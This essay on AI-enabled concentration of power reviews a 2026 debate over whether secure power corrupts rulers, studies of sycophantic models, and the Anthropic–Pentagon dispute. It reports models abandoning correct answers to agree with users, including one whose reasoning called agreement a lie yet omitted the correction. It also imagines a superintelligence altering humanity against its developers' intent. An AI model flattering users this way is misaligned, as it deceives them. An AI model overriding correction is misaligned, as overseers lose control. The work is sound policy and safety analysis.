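Suppose a company would lose 100 (L) if it were punished for breaking a promise. While regulators, staff and rivals are strong, the chance of punishment (e) might be 80%, and the company will keep any promise that requires it to give up 80 or less. As its lead grows, its staff become easier to replace and its government depends on it more. If e falls to 10%, the company will keep only promises that require it to give up 10 or less. Keeping its promise to share power also means giving up more, because it has more power to share. Once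 it has a decisive advantage, e is zero, and only its own conscience can make it keep its promises.

An honest leader might keep her promises anyway, but she would also decide what they meant. OpenAI promises to make AGI benefit all of humanity. A leader could believe she was keeping that promise while imposing a future that most people hated, and nobody could make her accept a different interpretation.

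So safeguards have to take effect while other people can still enforce them. Everyone else must rely on a developer's good faith if it promises to hand over some of its control only after it has won. If it instead gives independent people a veto over training and computing power now, it would have to overpower or deceive them to regain that control, and they would have a chance to raise the alarm.

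Choosing when to act is difficult, because nobody may know that a company's lead has become decisive until it is too late to respond. Karnofsky's grey zone applies to power as well as to danger, since a lead may be alarming for a long time without being provably decisive. Waiting for proof would give the company most of that time to grow stronger. Acting early has risks too. A careful developer that gives up control while its rivals do not may lose to one of them, and the people who receive the vetoes could abuse them. Williams and Freund favour regulation partly because of the first risk, since a law can bind every developer in a country at once. But it cannot bind developers abroad without an international agreement, and it is only as trustworthy as the government that enforces it.

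## Whether secure, AI-backed power would corrupt or improve its holder

Once a company has a decisive advantage, everyone else depends on its leaders' good faith. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), thinks this could turn out well because absolute and secure power would bring out the good in most people. In 2026 he debated the idea on the forum LessWrong with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it. They privately revised their drafts in response to each other for about ten rounds over about a month, and still disagreed when they published. Both assumed that one person or a handful of people controls a superintelligent AI that does what its controllers intend.

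### Herd's case

Herd accepts that powerful people have often behaved badly, but he thinks they were ordinary people made worse by their circumstances. Every ruler so far could lose power, and many expected to die if they lost it. They competed with rivals for wealth and territory, and their advisers lied to them. He argues that a ruler with an unbeatable, honest AI would have nobody to fear, could become rich without taking anything from anyone, and could learn the truth by asking. Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies".

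Herd supports this with history. He argues that Russian nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money and only rarely out of cruelty, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. He also thinks incompetence and bad information killed far more people under dictators than malice did, and gives the Ryazan meat campaign as an example. His evidence on serfdom is thin, since he says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models.

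Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill. He thinks this covers nearly everyone, including most people diagnosed with psychopathy. If one powerful person gained control of a superintelligence and kept it for as long as they liked, Herd puts the chance of a good or very good future at 90 to 99%. He puts the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10%, because the person in control might be a sadist. Like Davidson, he thinks malevolent people are more common among the powerful than in the general population. He says he is very uncertain and that hardly anyone has studied the question.

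Herd would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better, and he would welcome a slowdown or a pause. He defends concentrated control only because he thinks it is less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent weapons or build even stronger AI.

### Replies from cousin_it and other readers

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually suffered more when their ruler's power was more absolute, and cites Leopold II's treatment of the Congolese. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with advanced AI could get without forcing anyone to work. cousin_it's other example is the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. Herd says that the Americans wanted their land. An AI-backed ruler might have all the land he could use, but cousin_it doubts that this would save his subjects. Such a ruler could create new creatures that he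 liked better than people, or keep only the people he liked. A well-meaning ruler could also impose his religion or ideology on everyone, for example by forcing gay people into conversion therapy.

One reader of the debate thought comfort would make a ruler complacent, because people often improve morally in response to something going wrong in their lives, and they tend to try distractions first. The reader imagined a three-year-old with an AI that gives him whatever he asks for. He could ask it to help him grow up, but he might never think of it, or he might first ask it to change him in a way that removed any wish to grow up.

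Herd replied that the ruler would not have to improve, because anyone who cares about other people's welfare even slightly more than he wants them to suffer could tell his AI to make their lives better. This argument does not depend on the claim that power purifies, because it assumes that most people are already good enough.

Herd also uses "purify" in an unusual sense, to mean that a ruler's beliefs and values become more coherent. He concedes that this is very bad if they were harmful to begin with. Joseph II, for example, might have remained certain that he knew what his subjects needed even if his beliefs and values had become more coherent.

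### Being safe and being unaccountable

Herd's ruler is safe because nobody can remove him, which also means nobody can hold him to account. But security and a lack of accountability don't have to go together.

| | Has to answer to others | Answers to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Has little to fear | A president who will retire on a pension | Leopold II in his dealings with the Congolese |
| Could die if he loses power | An elected leader in a country prone to coups | A dictator whose generals may turn on him |

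Some leaders with little to fear have still abused their power when they did not have to answer to anyone, which is evidence against the idea that fear explains most abuse. Leopold abused the Congolese even though he lived safely in Belgium and they could not threaten his life or his throne. Brazil's second-term mayors stole more than first-term mayors, though they had no more reason to fear for their lives. Experiments on unstable power gave mixed results. Insecure leaders sabotaged talented colleagues, while secure ones were more willing to cheat.

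Fear probably does make many rulers worse, but that is as good a reason to make losing power safe as to make it impossible. A pension and protection from revenge would relieve much of a leader's fear while still letting voters and courts remove him. To justify preferring a ruler nobody can remove, Herd needs evidence that accountability adds little once the fear is gone, and the evidence from Brazilian mayors suggests that it adds something. He could reply that the mayors stole because they wanted money, which his ruler would have plenty of. But then the ruler's good conduct would depend more on his wealth than on his security.

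A second reader pointed out that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore try to control culture so that people kept admiring him. Herd agreed that this was a good point, but thought such worries were much milder than the fear that rebels will torture your family. He added that the easiest way to win admiration would be to give people what they want. A ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him, though Herd doubts that this would satisfy someone who wanted real approval. Ceauşescu, however, accepted crowds that his officials had assembled. A ruler who feared only contempt would still have a reason to silence his critics.

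### When generosity costs almost nothing

Herd's argument about wealth is stronger. A ruler who owned most of a vast AI-run economy could make everyone else rich and hardly notice the cost.

A variation on the earlier toy model of a selfish ruler, again with invented numbers, shows how much difference this could make. Suppose AI has made people's work so cheap that spending G on public goods produces only 2√G of output. The ruler takes half of the output and pays for G, and his subjects keep the other half. He cares about them a little, so he values each unit they keep at 0.1. Let λ be the value he puts on a unit of his own wealth. It starts at 1 and falls as he gets richer, because another billion means less to someone who already has a trillion. He chooses G to make this as large as possible:

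λ × (√G − G) + 0.1 × √G

The answer is

√G = 0.5 + 0.05/λ

The table compares this ruler with one who is indifferent to his subjects and one who slightly dislikes them.

| Value of his own wealth (λ) | Spending with some goodwill (0.1) | Spending with indifference (0) | Spending with slight ill will (−0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.25 | 0 |
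| 0.001 | 2,550 | 0.25 | 0 |

When λ is 1, all three rulers spend about the same, so their subjects could hardly tell them apart. As λ falls, the ruler with some goodwill becomes far more generous. The indifferent ruler's spending stays the same, because he spends only what pays him back. The ruler with slight ill will eventually spends nothing, because hurting his subjects now costs him almost nothing. Great wealth therefore exaggerates whatever the ruler already feels toward his subjects, and his record from before he was rich may not show which kind of ruler he is.

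The generous ruler spends far more than he collects in tax, so the money has to come from AI-run industry. In reality he would probably just hand out cash, which would strengthen Herd's case.

Herd expects goodwill to be common, because most people care for children and pets and very few give nothing to charity. cousin_it has argued elsewhere that charity is not the only urge powerful people would indulge, since some of them also enjoy lording it over others. He thinks we can't assume people are better than their record so far, and points to homelessness that rich societies could easily prevent. Studies of ordinary wealth also give Herd's view little support, since richer people were barely more helpful in private, though nobody in those studies was rich enough to run out of uses for money.

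Rivals would also keep λ high, because whatever a ruler spent on his subjects he could not spend on staying ahead. cousin_it expects the rulers who care least about ordinary people to win such contests. Herd agrees that competition would be dangerous but thinks it would be brief. He adds that even 1% of a vastly larger economy could make people richer than they have ever been.

Goodwill can also be selective, so a ruler might enrich one group and neglect another. And the model covers only wealth. A ruler could make all his subjects millionaires and still never hold an election. Letting them choose their own government would mean giving up control, and AI does not make control more plentiful as it does goods.

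### Whether the ruler would hear the truth

An honest AI would spare a ruler many mistakes. If Khrushchev could have sent one to count Ryazan's cattle, he would probably have discovered the fraud within days. Herd admits that today's AI is highly sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear instead of what is true. He expects this to improve before AI can take over the world, because a system that cannot tell truth from imagination would be bad at strategy. A ruler who wanted flattery would then have to ask for it, so he would know that he had requested the praise.

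Flattery was widespread in the AI models tested in 2025. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When an online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

The researchers also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering model felt about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they were right, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the flattering model was less likely to mention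 the other person's point of view.

In another of the experiments, flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A dishonest AI would therefore mislead a ruler more easily if he thought it was honest.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models hold out against a persistent user. Another AI played a confidently mistaken user and argued for up to 25 turns, for a false fact in some conversations and for a stereotype in others. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's view as its own.

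| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8% of cases in which the model did not give the right answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

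Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 50 to 89% of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that they detect metal, and did not agree with the user until the twelfth turn. In its reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply contained none.

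This is a serious problem for Herd's prediction. He is probably right that more capable AI will be better at working out what is true. But these models often had the right answer and still agreed with the user, although their written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why they did so. Greater capability could therefore produce flattery that is harder to detect. Developers may well find ways to train this behaviour out, but they would have to train for honesty directly, because greater capability may not bring it.

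A ruler who wanted honesty from an AI could get much more of it by asking. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same OpenAI model different standing instructions and then challenged its answers. It was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, and 8.7% when told to prioritise agreement. The model often gave way even when nobody had asked it to, but a few sentences of instruction made it much more or much less accurate.

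About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or improve their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. Those who discussed policy with it were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinions. That could be good for a ruler, but it is unpleasant, and he could stop it with a one-sentence instruction to the AI.

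Herd accepts that leaders tend to collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions and commit further to bad decisions. They might therefore tell their AI to flatter them, though he thinks someone bold enough to seize control is unlikely to have this weakness. Mao was bold enough to win a civil war, but he still dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticizing him. A ruler could likewise ignore an honest AI that pointed out his mistakes.

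### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

cousin_it thinks a ruler would refuse from the start to have an AI that second-guessed him. As evidence, he cites the American government's demands on Anthropic.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Anthropic's Claude models widely. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department would now contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal, and said that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. He wrote that the government had threatened to label the company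 a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American firm, and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the restrictions.

Anthropic received the label on 4 March. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in work directly for the department. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the government's fear that overly constrained models could shut down during important military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to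 reconsider in October. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

cousin_it overstates the demand when he says that the government wanted no restrictions at all, since it asked for lawful uses. There is also a reasonable case that an elected government, and not a private company, should decide what its armed forces may do. And the dispute concerned which tasks the AI would perform, not what it would tell its users. An official could want an AI that carries out every lawful order and also reports bad news honestly.

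The dispute is therefore weak evidence that rulers want flattery, but better evidence that powerful customers will press developers to remove refusals, perhaps for understandable reasons. Here the government had to defend itself in court, and it lost one of the two rulings. A government with a decisive advantage could change what counts as lawful, and "any lawful use" would then no longer limit it.

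### Good intentions over a long reign

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long reign. Suppose a ruler starts out well, but each year there is a 1% chance that either his values change for the worse or he makes a serious mistake and will not admit it. If he never recovers, the chance that he is still ruling well is 61% after 50 years and 37% after 100.

The 1% is invented. Studies of long tenure cannot supply a real figure because they don't separate changes in character from entrenchment and outdated ideas. A constant rate may also be too pessimistic, because some people are steadier than others. If half of all rulers have a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but after a century 53% are still ruling well.

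Recovery matters even more than the rate of failure in the long run. Let h be the yearly chance that a good ruler goes wrong, and r the yearly chance that a bad one recovers. Over a very long time,

share of good years = r / (r + h)

With h at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Yearly chance of recovery (r) | Chance of good rule in year 100 | Long-run share of good years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
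| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 0% | 37% | 0% |

In the model, the long-run share does not depend on how the ruler starts out. This fits Herd's claim that a ruler's values when he takes control matter less than what he concludes after decades or centuries of reflection. But if r is very small, the ruler will probably end up bad in the model, however good he was at first.

Countries have mostly recovered from bad rule because the ruler lost an election, was overthrown by rebels, or died. If AI gave a ruler a decisive advantage that prevented all three, recovery would depend on the ruler deciding to change course.

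Rulers do sometimes have changes of heart. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 260 BC and later had inscriptions carved expressing remorse for the deaths, though he kept the territory. George Washington and Joseph II are weaker examples. Washington's will freed the people he enslaved, but only after his death, and Joseph withdrew most of his reforms in Hungary when he was facing revolts.

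Herd expects people with unlimited time and good advice to have second thoughts more often. He doubts that anyone can hold a grudge for centuries, and expects boredom and curiosity to unsettle bad ideas. He also thinks people rarely make it impossible for themselves to change their minds, because they would lose freedom. But a ruler could do it by accident, for example by asking his AI to remove his doubts because they made him unhappy. He could guard against this by giving other people the power to correct him, and the safest time to do that would be while he still ruled well, though he would also see the least need for it then.

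### One holder, a small group or everyone

Herd thinks a small group in joint control would probably be safer than one person, because a single sadist would be less likely to get his way. Suppose each of five members has a 5% chance of having strongly dark traits, and the group decides by majority vote. Members with dark traits would be in the majority only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a single ruler.

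But the chance that at least one of the five has them is 23%. If such a member has more than about a 22% chance of pushing out the others, the group becomes more dangerous than a single ruler. Stalin did push out the other Bolshevik leaders. Herd therefore adds the condition that the AI must be built so that no member can gain from a power struggle. The AI would have to refuse one member's orders to spy on, imprison or kill another, and no member could be able to retrain it alone.

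A group can also agree on something terrible. Herd himself suspects that the Russian nobles helped one another believe that serfdom was just. Five people who share an ideology or a fortune may treat one another fairly and everyone else badly.

Herd does not think more holders would always be better. If each person with weapon-inventing AI had a 0.1% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe among a thousand such people would be about 63%. Preventing this might take constant surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide access was meant to avoid.

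cousin_it replies that defences would improve too. One person's AI might design a virus, but another's could design the cure, and governments would notice anyone building larger weapons. He also argues that spreading power has usually helped the people it affects, and notes that the great famines of British India ended with independence. Another reader objected that a single weapon with no good defence would be enough for disaster. One more suggested a compromise, in which most people could use the AI but nobody could change its restrictions alone. Herd and cousin_it agree that it would be better to avoid both concentrated control and unlimited access.

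### Obedient AI or AI with good values

If developers knew how to build an AI that acts on good values, both debaters would prefer it to one that obeys whoever controls it. cousin_it thinks the technical risks of the two designs are about equal. His main reason for the preference is that power can change a human controller, whereas an AI with good values would try to protect people from such changes and would refuse to help a ruler who turned cruel.

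But developers might get the values wrong. In another discussion with cousin_it, a defender of obedience imagined developers who train an assistant never to write erotica. Its superintelligent successor concludes that human sexuality is immoral and alters everyone to remove it. An AI that accepts correction gives people a chance to notice and fix such a mistake. cousin_it answered that such an AI is not much easier to build than one with good values, because it must not manipulate the people who correct it, and deciding what counts as manipulation requires considerable moral judgement. The defender agreed about extremely powerful AI but thought developers could more easily train current systems to follow legitimate instructions and not resist retraining.

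Suppose developers have an even chance of giving an AI the right values, and nobody can change them afterwards. A well-meaning human ruler with a 1% yearly risk of failure and no chance of recovery would be the better choice for the first 68 years, and the AI would be better after that. If the human had a 10% yearly chance of recovery, the human would remain the better choice indefinitely. The case for giving an AI fixed values, rather than having it obey a human, is therefore strongest when nothing can correct that human.

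The choice also affects who holds power. If an AI follows its own values, the people who chose those values have made a decision for everyone, perhaps forever. Even an obedient AI may influence its ruler through its advice. One reader of the debate pointed out that the AI could honestly tell the ruler he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, or say the same of Christianity, and that its recommendation might shape the future.

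Developers can also combine the two approaches by building AI that obeys most instructions but refuses a short list of abuses, roughly as Anthropic's constitution for Claude does. How much those refusals protect people depends on who can change the list, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments and companies will fight over who controls it.
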